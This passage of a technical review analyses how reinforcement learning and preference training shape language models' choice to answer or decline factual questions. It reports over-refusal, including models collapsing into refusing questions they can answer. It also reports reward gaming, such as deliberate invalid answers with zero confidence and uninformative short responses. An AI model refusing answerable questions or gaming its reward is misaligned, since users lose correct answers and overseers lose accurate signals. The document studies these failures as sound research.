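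Che and colleagues prove that the minimum answer rate under forward KL (which they call "reverse") is proportional to β. At an answer rate of 1.9%, a model that always chooses its more probable option still refuses everything, so forward KL alone doesn't restore useful coverage. But it does keep some answers in the training samples, from which the model can learn which questions are worth answering. Che and colleagues don't report training a language model with forward KL. Forward KL may also perform worse on other tasks, since *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better when training a small Qwen model on mathematical reasoning.

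Che and colleagues write that standard practice uses reverse KL, whose gradient fades as the model approaches refusing everything. This is true of the written objective, but often not of the code. GRPO code often puts the k3 estimator into the loss, which gives the gradient of forward KL instead. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls the resulting protection incidental, because it comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise.

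That protection is unreliable when answers are rare, because k3 uses the policy's own samples. At v = −10, only one sample in 22,000 is an answer, and nearly all of the push back towards answering comes from that sample, whose gradient is about 19,000 times the usual size. Most training batches would contain no answers, and gradient clipping would remove most of the effect of any that appeared. Forward KL protects the answer rate more reliably if developers sample from the reference model, or compare the two models' full probabilities at the token that determines whether the model answers.

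### How group normalisation changes the error penalty

The standard version of GRPO divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, seven of which are refusals. The answer's score before and after this division is:

| The one answer is | Reward | Minus group average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
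| Correct | 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 9 | −9 | −7.88 | −2.65 |

When only one response in a group of G answers the question, the size of its reward cancels because that reward also determines the standard deviation. Its normalised score is always +√(G − 1) or −√(G − 1), so the average push towards answering is proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. The model therefore trains as if λ were 1, whatever penalty the developer chose.

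With an error penalty of λ = 4.5, a model should decline a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, because answering loses 0.65 points on average. If the model already declines almost always, group normalisation pushes it to answer more often. Once it answers often enough that groups contain several answers, training pushes it back towards declining, as intended. The answer rate on such questions therefore settles near 1/G, where G is the group size, and depends more on G than on the error penalty.

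The distortion does not always prevent collapse. In the worked example, the average chance of being right is 39%, so 2q − 1 is negative on average and a shared gate still closes. If the average were 60%, the push would turn positive once answers became rare. The model would then keep answering at some low rate, but it would use the wrong criterion to choose which questions to answer.

Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training only a small gate on fixed features of a real model, using the model's own graded answers to compute the rewards. When answers were rare, changing λ made no difference at any setting they tried. Changing the group size from 64 to 256 shifted the answer rate at which the distortion begins by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

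Other work finds the same cancellation in different settings. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents received an extra reward for predicting their next observation. Varying that reward's weight over a tenfold range had no visible effect on the size of the updates, and training collapsed at every weight.

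Developers can leave out the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division also pushes models towards overconfident predictions, while subtracting the average alone leaves the estimates roughly unbiased. However, *GDPO* (2026) found that leaving it out can destabilise training with several rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way to call software tools produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under standard GRPO.

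When every sampled response to a question is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and have no effect on training. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals. Some developers discard such groups and sample again. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average effect of the reward unchanged for the same number of generated responses. But it weakens the divergence penalty, by a factor of 125 in this example, because each training step applies the penalty once and now uses 125 times as many responses.

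### The collapse in language models

In their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. They built the training set so that answering everything would lose points. The model was right between 15% and 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The error penalty was 4.5, which makes answering worthwhile above 82% confidence.

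Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the response. The experimenters could therefore read the probability of answering directly from the model. Because they did not use group normalisation, a distorted error penalty cannot explain what followed. Nor can a faulty KL estimate, because they subtracted the reverse-KL penalty from the reward, as *A Comedy of Estimators* recommends.

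On 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. After 8,000 steps it was below 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had lost almost none of its knowledge. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, 256 forced answers at each checkpoint were enough to establish with 95% confidence that answering was still worthwhile. Yet on a typical question in this set, the chance of receiving a correct answer had dropped from about 95% to under 1%.

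A control run used the same questions and random numbers, but ignored the rewards from the low-accuracy questions and kept the divergence penalty on them. In all three pairs of runs, the control's median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. This shows that the rewards from the low-accuracy questions made the model stop answering the high-accuracy ones. The comparison is only indirect evidence about the penalty, because both runs in each pair included it. It shows that the reverse KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, but not whether the collapse would have been faster without it.

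The final gradients agree with the theory. On a fixed set of test questions, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of exactly zero, and the gradient from the gate's part of the penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control had a size of 108.

Che and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version, once with each setup. Its median probability of answering started at 0.555, because this model already declined about half the questions it could answer. The median fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still left many questions unanswered. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

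The recovery supports the prediction that the collapsed state is temporary. A developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have gained little from it, though, and one run cannot show how long recovery usually takes. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" in training with λ = 1.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose to remove the option of refusing during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence p between 0 and 1. Its reward is

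W · Y + 1 − (Y − p)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and W is the weight on correctness. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well probabilities match outcomes. After training, the system shows an answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), so a developer can change λ without retraining the model.

If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports confidence p, the average reward is Wq + 1 − q + 2pq − p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(q − p), so training moves p towards q. The slope has no factor that vanishes when p is low, so a model that reports 1% confidence on a question it gets right 95% of the time receives a strong correction.

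The slope of the expected reward with respect to accuracy q is W − 1 + 2p, where p is the reported confidence and W is the weight on correctness. The reward needs this separate term for correctness because, with W = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With W = 2, the honest report earns 1.39 and the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues require W to be above 1, since at exactly 1 a model with zero confidence gains nothing from a slight improvement in accuracy.

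The closest earlier method comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Its reward, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), corresponds to W = 1. In a toy prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with this reward reached 34% accuracy. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, accuracy fell to 0% because the model learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence. Having a model report its confidence therefore protects accuracy only with a suitable scoring rule.

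Che and colleagues used W = 2 and the same mixture of questions as before. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05. The accuracy figures count every answer the model produced, including those that would be withheld under the threshold, so they don't measure the precision of the answers a user would see.

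Unlike the collapsed runs, these runs use a different reward, produce an answer to learn from on every question, and apply the divergence penalty only to the content of answers. Because these differences occur together, the improvement does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The size of the gain also depended on the training setup. A shorter run with a different optimiser raised coverage to only about 0.60 and left the Brier score almost unchanged.

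A small additional component computed the model's confidence from the network's internal state after reading the question, so the model did not have to state its confidence in words. This component was the main limitation at 1.5 billion parameters. It initially approved only 47% of the questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a similar design on the larger Qwen3-14B. The original model answered every question, and a separately trained copy estimated whether each answer was right. Compared with a calibrated filter based on the original model's own confidence, this raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On the NQ-Open questions, it beat the filter but scored lower than refusing everything. Setting the threshold at deployment instead of during training avoids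 the collapse into refusing everything, but the confidence estimates may not be reliable on new kinds of question.

### How widely the result applies

Che and colleagues experimented only with Qwen2.5 models and questions that have short factual answers. They chose the mixture of questions to satisfy the conditions for collapse. Ordinary training data may not satisfy these conditions, and they suggest this is one reason why TruthRL, a method that trains with λ = 1, reduced errors without runaway refusal. In the worked example, answering everything would stop losing points if λ were below 0.64.

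The single-token gate also simplifies the problem. An ordinary model can decline in many wordings, or begin an answer and then express doubt, and the experiments did not test such refusals. The theorem does not cover a full language model that uses the same weights for answers and refusals, so the only evidence of collapse in such a model comes from the experiments.

Direct preference optimisation should behave differently, because its training pairs are not sampled from the policy as it changes. If there is one stock refusal and the content of answers stays fixed, then for a pair in which a correct answer is preferred to the refusal, the policy's margin changes one for one with v. The slope of the loss therefore contains no σ′(v). With β = 0.1, the push towards answering grows from 0.05 to 0.077 as v falls from 2 to −10, whereas in reinforcement learning it shrinks by a factor of 2,300 over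 the same range.

DPO can still lead to over-refusal. If 80% of the pairs favour refusing and a single logit v controls whether the model answers any question, the loss is lowest at v = v₀ + ln(0.2/0.8)/β, where v₀ is the reference model's logit. With v₀ = 2, the model then answers 65% of the time at β = 1 but less than one time in 100,000 at β = 0.1. The reference model limits the drift only if β is large enough. But even at low answer rates, the pairs that favour answering keep their full effect, so the network can keep learning to distinguish the two groups of questions.

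## Results from training on preference pairs

Several groups have used DPO to train models to decline questions. They ran controlled comparisons to test the effects of the supervised term, the starting model and the training data. None of them varied β, removed the reference model or added an explicit KL penalty while keeping the rest of the abstention training fixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about the reference term.

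### Llama 2 on TriviaQA

In an early experiment, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-2-7b-chat on their TriviaQA pairs. They used a version of the model that they had fine-tuned on half of the labelled questions as both the starting point and the reference model, so it had already learned the refusal sentence. They trained for one pass over the pairs with β = 0.1 and included a supervised term on the chosen response in the loss, with α = 0.01. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on the full set of labelled questions without DPO.

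The table gives results on 11,313 test questions, as shares of all questions. A correct refusal means declining a question labelled unknown.

| | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% |
| Supervised training | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% |
| DPO with supervised term | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% |
| Best of ten samples | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% |

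Cheng and colleagues also report the supervised model's other two outcomes. It declined a question labelled known in 19.24% of all cases and answered wrongly in 6.00%. Its coverage was therefore 28.57 + 6.00 = 34.57%, and its precision was 28.57/34.57, or about 82.6%. It declined 43% of the questions labelled known.

The same calculation is not possible for DPO from the main table, because the remaining 22.11% of questions are a mixture of wrong answers and refusals of known questions in unknown proportions. If all of them were refusals, coverage would be 39.3% and precision 100%; if all were wrong answers, the figures would be 61.4% and 64%. Either way, the DPO model answered more questions than the supervised one, but its precision could have been higher or lower.

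A rough estimate suggests that the DPO model's score was lower than the supervised model's. Answers to questions labelled unknown made up 8.76% of all cases for the supervised model and 16.36% for the DPO model. If all the supervised model's errors were on such questions, and the DPO model got them wrong at the same rate, the DPO model's coverage would be about 50% and its precision about 78%. Per 100 questions, it would give 10.7 more right answers than the supervised model and 5.2 more wrong ones. That raises the score only if λ is below about 2, whereas the ten-out-of-ten labels imply a λ of 9 or more.

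DPO may have increased coverage because of how Cheng and colleagues built the pairs. They needed only one correct response to make a pair for a known question, but for an unknown question they needed a wrong answer from a model that had already learned to decline many such questions. The pairs may therefore have favoured answering. The two methods also differed in learning rate, number of training stages and use of the labelled data. Cheng and colleagues do not report scores for the reference model, so the table does not show how much DPO improved on it.

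Best-of-ten sampling had the highest truthful rate of any method while staying close to the reference model. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs, sampled ten responses from the model that had seen half the data, and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing the best of n samples gives a reverse KL of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n from the distribution that produced them, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. This evidence is indirect because the method replaces DPO with a different procedure that generates ten responses to every question.

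### What the supervised term contributed

Cheng and colleagues repeated DPO with five values of α and two labelling rules. Each cell gives the truthful rate:

| A question counts as known if | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten samples are right | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |
| At least five of ten are right | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |

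With the strict labels, the term raised the truthful rate by up to 11.75 points. With the looser ones, it lowered the rate by about two points at every weight. (The two rows use different labels for the test questions, so only values within a row are comparable.)

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to malformed refusals. Without the supervised term, the model trained on strict labels sometimes failed to write the refusal sentence correctly. Their grader recognised a refusal by searching for that sentence, so a garbled refusal would count as a wrong answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better wording, with no change in which questions the model declined. The model trained on looser labels wrote the sentence correctly even without the term, so there were no such errors to fix.

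A very weak supervised term, with α = 0.01, was enough. The supervised loss is averaged over the refusal sentence's tokens, of which there are about 20, so the term pushes up the log-probability of the whole sentence with a strength of 0.01/20 = 0.0005. DPO's push at the start of training is β/2 = 0.05, a hundred times stronger. But unlike the supervised term, DPO can lower the log-probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

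DPO's advantage over supervised training also depends on α. At α = 0, DPO's truthful rate was 8.6 points below the 74.75% from supervised training. At α = 1, it was only one point above, which is less than two standard errors on a test of this size. The 77.89% in the ablation is also the main test result, so if Cheng and colleagues chose α from these figures, the main comparison slightly overstates DPO's advantage.

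This ablation is a controlled test of the supervised term, but that term pulls the model towards the chosen response, which may differ from what the reference model would say. If the strict rule labels a question unknown but the reference model still usually answers it, the supervised term pushes towards declining and a KL penalty would push towards answering. On questions that the reference model already declines, both terms favour the same refusal sentence. Since the reference model had learned that sentence, a KL penalty might have prevented the malformed refusals equally well, but the ablation cannot show this.

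### Questions from a different source

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, without further training. Their strict rule labelled 75% of these questions unknown, compared with 55% for TriviaQA. The supervised model had a truthful rate of 69.92%, and the DPO model 66.51%.

DPO still produced more correct answers (20.91% against 15.93%), but its correct refusals fell from 53.99% to 45.60%, which outweighed the gain. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which encouraged the model to answer. The same tendency had raised the truthful rate on TriviaQA, where more of the questions were labelled known. DPO may therefore have mainly changed how willing the model was to answer, rather than how well it could tell which answers it knew. Testing this would require comparing the two models when they answer the same share of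 questions.

The DPO model could still decline questions. On ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, both it and the supervised model declined 98% of the time. Cheng and colleagues counted the DPO model's refusals there by searching for a fragment of the refusal sentence, because the model sometimes reworded the rest.

### Divide-Then-Align

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, trained models that receive three Wikipedia passages with each question. Such a model can take the answer from the passages or from its own knowledge, so they sorted the training questions into four categories. They tested the model's own knowledge with the ten-out-of-ten rule, without passages, and asked GPT-4o whether the passages contained or implied the answer. Each category had its own preference pairs:

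| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer based on the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answers with or without the passages |
| No | No | Refusal | Wrong answers with or without the passages; the correct answer |

In the last category, training penalises even correct answers. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers without evidence would encourage speculation. A user who cares only about whether answers are right or wrong would think this penalty trains the model to refuse too often.

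The loss has three parts: a DPO loss, a supervised loss on the chosen response with a weight of 1, and a classification loss with a weight of 0.5, which trains an extra output of the network to predict the question's category. Sun and colleagues use β for the weight of the supervised loss, so their β does not control divergence. They say they use the standard DPO loss, but the formula they print contains only the policy's probabilities, so it is unclear whether they used a reference model.

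Sun and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time and tested each version on 3,000 questions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that earlier researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. This starting model never declined a question. In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or, in the last category, declined, so it is similar to the truthful rate. Coverage and overall correctness are derived from the precision and recall they report.

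| | Accuracy | Coverage | Precision | Overall correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 100% | 46.2% | 46% |
| All three losses | 64.1% | 64% | 65.5% | 42% |
| Without DPO | 52.4% | 38% | 67.8% | 26% |
| Without the supervised loss | 37.1% | 98% | 36.5% | 36% |
| Without classification | 63.1% | 66% | 63.3% | 42% |

According to the accompanying text, accuracy drops from 63.7% to 38.8% without the supervised loss, but those are the recall figures for removing DPO. The precision and correctness figures are slightly lower than under the usual definitions because they do not count a right answer to a question in the last category as correct.

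Removing the DPO loss made the model much too cautious. It gained only 2.3 points of precision, while its correct answers fell from 42% to 26% of all questions. Cheng and colleagues' supervised model had a similar weakness. In both experiments, examples where refusing is wrong seem to have helped preserve coverage, though neither experiment shows that the reference model contributed.

Removing the supervised loss had the opposite effect. After DPO without it, the model declined less than 2% of questions and answered the rest less accurately than before training. Sun and colleagues had added the supervised loss because they saw DPO mostly lowering the probability of the rejected responses without raising that of the chosen ones. If probability moved from both responses in a pair to other text, that would explain both failures. The learning rate was a hundred times the one Cheng and colleagues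 used for DPO, which may have reduced accuracy further.

When Sun and colleagues used no wrong answers as rejected responses, coverage rose from 64% to 84% and precision fell from 65.5% to 53.8%. The classification loss had only a one-point effect, which could easily be chance because they trained each version only once.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the starting model got 27% of questions right. Training with the full method on the original three datasets lowered this to 18%, at 44% coverage. Training on HotpotQA instead raised it to 31%, at 63% coverage. As with Cheng and colleagues' DPO model, the balance between answering and declining did not carry over well to new questions.

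### Starting from a model that can already decline

Without the supervised term, Cheng and colleagues' model still had a truthful rate of 66%, while Sun and colleagues' model almost never declined, possibly because only Cheng and colleagues' model had learned the refusal sentence before DPO. If a model almost never refuses, DPO has to raise the probability of a refusal from near zero. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

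Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, made a closer comparison using long responses such as biographies, in which a model can state some facts and admit uncertainty about others. The preferred response replaced some false claims with statements like "I am not sure when she was born". The worst response expressed uncertainty about true claims instead. *LoGU* compared DPO alone with its full method, which begins with supervised training on the preferred responses and then applies DPO, using the supervised model as both starting point and reference.

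They measured factual accuracy, the share of definite claims that are true (precision for claims instead of questions). They also measured uncertainty accuracy, the share of expressed doubts that concern something the model gets wrong when asked directly. Across two models and three datasets, DPO alone always had lower uncertainty accuracy than DPO after supervised training, by 4 to 10 points. Its factual accuracy was higher in three of the six cases and lower in the other three. Prior supervised training therefore helped the models express doubt about the right facts, but did not consistently make their definite claims more reliable.

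This is indirect evidence about the reference model, because the full method changed both the starting point and the reference, and also involved more training. Separating these effects would require a run that starts from the supervised model but uses the original model as the reference.

Yang and colleagues also counted claims per response, which shows what the responses lost in the DPO stage. The figures below are for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, an expression of doubt earns 0, and an error incurs a penalty. The last column gives the penalty above which the DPO stage raises the score.

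| Dataset | True claims, before → after DPO | False claims, before → after DPO | DPO worthwhile if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 13.6 → 12.3 | 11.4 → 6.5 | 0.3 |
| LongFact | 24.9 → 21.8 | 3.2 → 2.1 | 2.8 |
| WildHallu | 21.9 → 18.9 | 5.7 → 3.5 | 1.3 |

On biographies, DPO removed almost four false claims for each true one it lost. On LongFact, where most of the model's claims were already true, it lost nearly three true claims for each false one it removed. Factual accuracy improved on all three datasets, so this difference can't be seen from accuracy alone. DPO also made these models assert less, whereas it made Cheng and colleagues' model answer more. Its effect on coverage evidently depends on the preference pairs and the starting model's errors.

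### How labels change coverage

The labels can change coverage as much as the loss does. Cheng and colleagues repeated their supervised training of Llama 2 with labels that described what two other models knew, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. Both sets marked more questions as unknown. The results follow from the four outcomes that they report for each run:

| Source of the labels | Coverage | Precision | Overall correctness |
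|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 34.6% | 82.6% | 28.6% |
| Mistral | 21.7% | 84.7% | 18.4% |
| Baichuan | 10.6% | 83.8% | 8.9% |

Coverage fell by more than two-thirds, but precision hardly changed. With the Baichuan labels, the model gave 19.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 4.3 fewer wrong ones, so it was no better at selecting which questions to decline.

The proportion of known and unknown questions in the training data can also affect how often a model answers. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained models with a supervised loss on 20,000 examples and varied the share in which the model should answer. As this share grew, the models gave more right answers and more wrong answers on the test questions. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and weaker on two harder datasets. Two DPO experiments that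 use different proportions may differ in coverage even with the same β and reference model.

An and colleagues also found that leaving out doubtful labels helps. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the model could answer a question. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on either the quarter of questions on which the classifier was most certain or the quarter on which it was least certain. On TriviaQA, a combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones was 77.6 with the most certain quarter and 73.2 with the least certain. The training was supervised and used no reference term, so these results show how much the data alone can change the outcome.

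### Losses without a reference, and different values of β

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three models that accept images and text, and tested them on questions that the image cannot answer, where the right response is always to decline. After supervised training or ORPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, the models declined between 84% and 95% of these questions. After DPO, they declined 40%, 31% and 89%.

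Two of the DPO models may have failed to learn to decline because the basic DPO loss lacks the supervised loss on the chosen response that ORPO includes. This explanation is at least as plausible as interference from the reference model, since DPO also often failed to teach a clean refusal without supervised training on it in the ablations by Cheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. Suresh and colleagues say that these comparisons do not isolate a specific mechanism.

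High refusal rates can also be misleading. Suresh and colleagues found that post-training sometimes produced responses that used the language of refusal but still attempted an answer. A grader that searches for a refusal phrase would count these as abstentions, even if the user reads a wrong answer. Every question in the main test was also unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Suresh and colleagues checked for this blanket refusal separately, using requests to describe an image.

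*Antislop* (2025) did vary β, but it trained the model to avoid overused items in its writing, not to decline questions. It trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to avoid 1,000 such items, with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At β = 1, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the model suppressed the unwanted items by only 74.7%. At lower values, quality fell markedly. If abstention behaves in the same way, a large β would protect the model's existing answers but teach it less about when to decline. However, a different preference method, trained on the same data, suppressed 94.4% of the unwanted items and also lost less than 1% in quality, so the trade-off was not inevitable.

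## Results from reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty

Unlike the experiments with preference pairs, those below train on responses from the current policy and usually include an explicit KL penalty. Only one research group varied the penalty's weight, and they evaluated its effect on open-ended writing, not abstention.

### A reward that treats refusals like correct answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, filtered to keep those that called for facts. The model being trained generated eight responses to each prompt, and a larger Qwen model checked each response against passages from saved web pages. A response received a reward of 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 if it found any,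 however many it found.

Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. This reward corresponds to an infinite error penalty λ, because a right answer earns no more than a refusal. A model that refused every prompt would get the highest possible reward, and only the KL penalty in the objective counteracts this. Chen and colleagues say the penalty is meant to retain the base model's probability of correct answers.

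The optimal policy for this reward almost never answers wrongly, and it keeps the reference model's ratio of correct answers to refusals. If the reference model answers a training question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time and declines 5% of the time, the optimal policy answers correctly about 80% of the time and declines about 20% of the time.

The coefficient β was 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model. Chen and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss, so the penalty has the gradient of forward KL.

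### Effects on short answers

The main tests of abstention were PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Averaged over the two tests, the share of questions that the 8B model answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Chen and colleagues also report precision before and after training, and the share of questions that the trained model declined. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

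| 8B model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 8.4% | 71.2% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 55.2% | 26.8% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, training removed 44.4 wrong answers and 2.4 right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.05. On GPQA it removed 21.7 wrong answers and 4.6 right ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.21. For many purposes, the trained model was still too willing to answer PopQA questions. At λ = 1 it would score −8.8 points per 100 questions, whereas refusing every question would score zero.

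In a second test, used to estimate over-refusal, the model had to answer every question. The trained model got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA right, slightly more than the original model did in the same test. If its answers would have been the same under both prompts, about 5% of its refusals on PopQA and 17% on GPQA withheld a right answer. On Zong and colleagues' measure, where random refusal scores zero, it scored 0.54 on PopQA and 0.35 on GPQA. Training therefore taught the model to choose fairly well which questions to decline, with no visible loss of knowledge.

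The KL penalty cannot explain the reduction in errors, because other rewards had very different effects. Chen and colleagues list one KL coefficient for each model size, so their reinforcement-learning runs on the 8B model appear to share β = 0.001. The rate of wrong short answers stayed at 58.4% with a language model's rating of general quality as the reward. It fell to 42.3% with VeriScore, which measures the share of claims that the evidence supports, and to 27.6% with the binary reward.

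The penalty also seems too weak to explain why the model kept answering. The original model answered about 92% of PopQA questions, so v₀ ≈ 2.4. With this reward and β = 0.001, the earlier gate formula gives a threshold for answering of 99.8% confidence. But the trained model answered 45% of the questions at 40% precision, so training must have ended long before it reached that optimum. The training prompts were ordinary user requests, so much of the change on short questions was a side effect of training on other kinds of text.

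Early stopping is another possible reason. Chen and colleagues ended training if any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. Those tests included the two that required the model to answer every PopQA or GPQA question, so the rule guarded against a large loss of knowledge. The rule also makes the good average on general tests (61.6 before training, 62.2 after) weaker evidence for the penalty. They evidently did not apply it in the same way to every run, since the VeriScore model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 23%.

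For the 4B model, wrong short answers fell from 68.7% to 41.9%. This is a smaller proportional reduction than for the 8B model, as one might expect given that the 4B model's penalty was three times as strong. But the models also differ in size and initial knowledge, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about the effect of β.

### The test of the KL coefficient

Chen and colleagues also varied β while keeping the binary reward. They report results for two values, 0.001 and 0.003, but don't say which model they used. At 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, which lowered its rate of false statements but also its AlpacaEval win rate. At 0.003, it stayed informative and still made fewer false statements. They give no numbers for either effect.

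The binary reward encourages brevity because each extra claim adds a chance of error. Before training, the 8B model made 30 claims in a typical biography. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 30-claim biography would be error-free 21% of the time, and a five-claim biography 77% of the time. Cutting 25 claims would raise the average reward by 0.56, even if nearly all of them were true.

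This controlled comparison of two penalty weights covers only open-ended writing. It reports no coverage or precision on questions that the model may decline, so it is indirect evidence about abstention. The analogy between the two tasks is reasonable, since a shortened biography and a refusal both earn the full reward by leaving things out. A penalty that keeps biographies informative might also keep the model answering short questions. It might equally preserve wrong answers, but this comparison could not show that because it did not score wrong answers separately.

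The result is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the 8B model used β = 0.001, the value that failed here. That model's AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. Its biographies became shorter, with 13.6 claims instead of 30, but the number of correct claims stayed almost the same (8.6 against 8.8). The results may differ because the comparison used the 4B model, for which Chen and colleagues chose 0.003, or because early stopping ended the 8B run before its responses became too short.

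It is also unclear from the objective why β = 0.003 should be enough. An extra 0.56 of reward would offset the penalty on 560 nats of divergence at β = 0.001 and on 187 nats at β = 0.003. Both are far more than the 45 to 69 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO on summaries. The stronger penalty may have slowed the drift towards short responses without changing the eventual result.

### Three-level rewards

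In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so λ = 1. They trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with β = 0.001 throughout. For comparison, they trained another model with a two-level reward that gave −1 to both refusals and wrong answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with and without web pages to consult.

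| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without web pages: before training | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% | 47% |
| Two-level reward | 42.8% | 0% | 57.2% | 43% |
| Three-level reward | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70% |
| With web pages: before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 53% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 74% |

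With web pages, the three-level reward improved both precision and overall correctness. Without web pages, the model had less to gain from learning to answer better, and it gave slightly fewer right answers than before. The drop in right answers was larger for Qwen2.5-7B. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, it declined 91% of the questions, so its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6% and its wrong ones from 76.7% to 5.3%.

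In a controlled comparison at the same β, the two rewards moved abstention in opposite directions. The penalty was too weak to preserve even the original model's 7.7% abstention rate when the reward discouraged abstention.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing and kept the other two rewards fixed. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to λ of 1/3, 1 and 3. As the reward increased, the share of questions declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Zhang and colleagues found a much more abrupt change when they varied this reward. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is best, but their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which amounts to setting λ = 1. For a user with λ = 3, the model trained with 0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions, while the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

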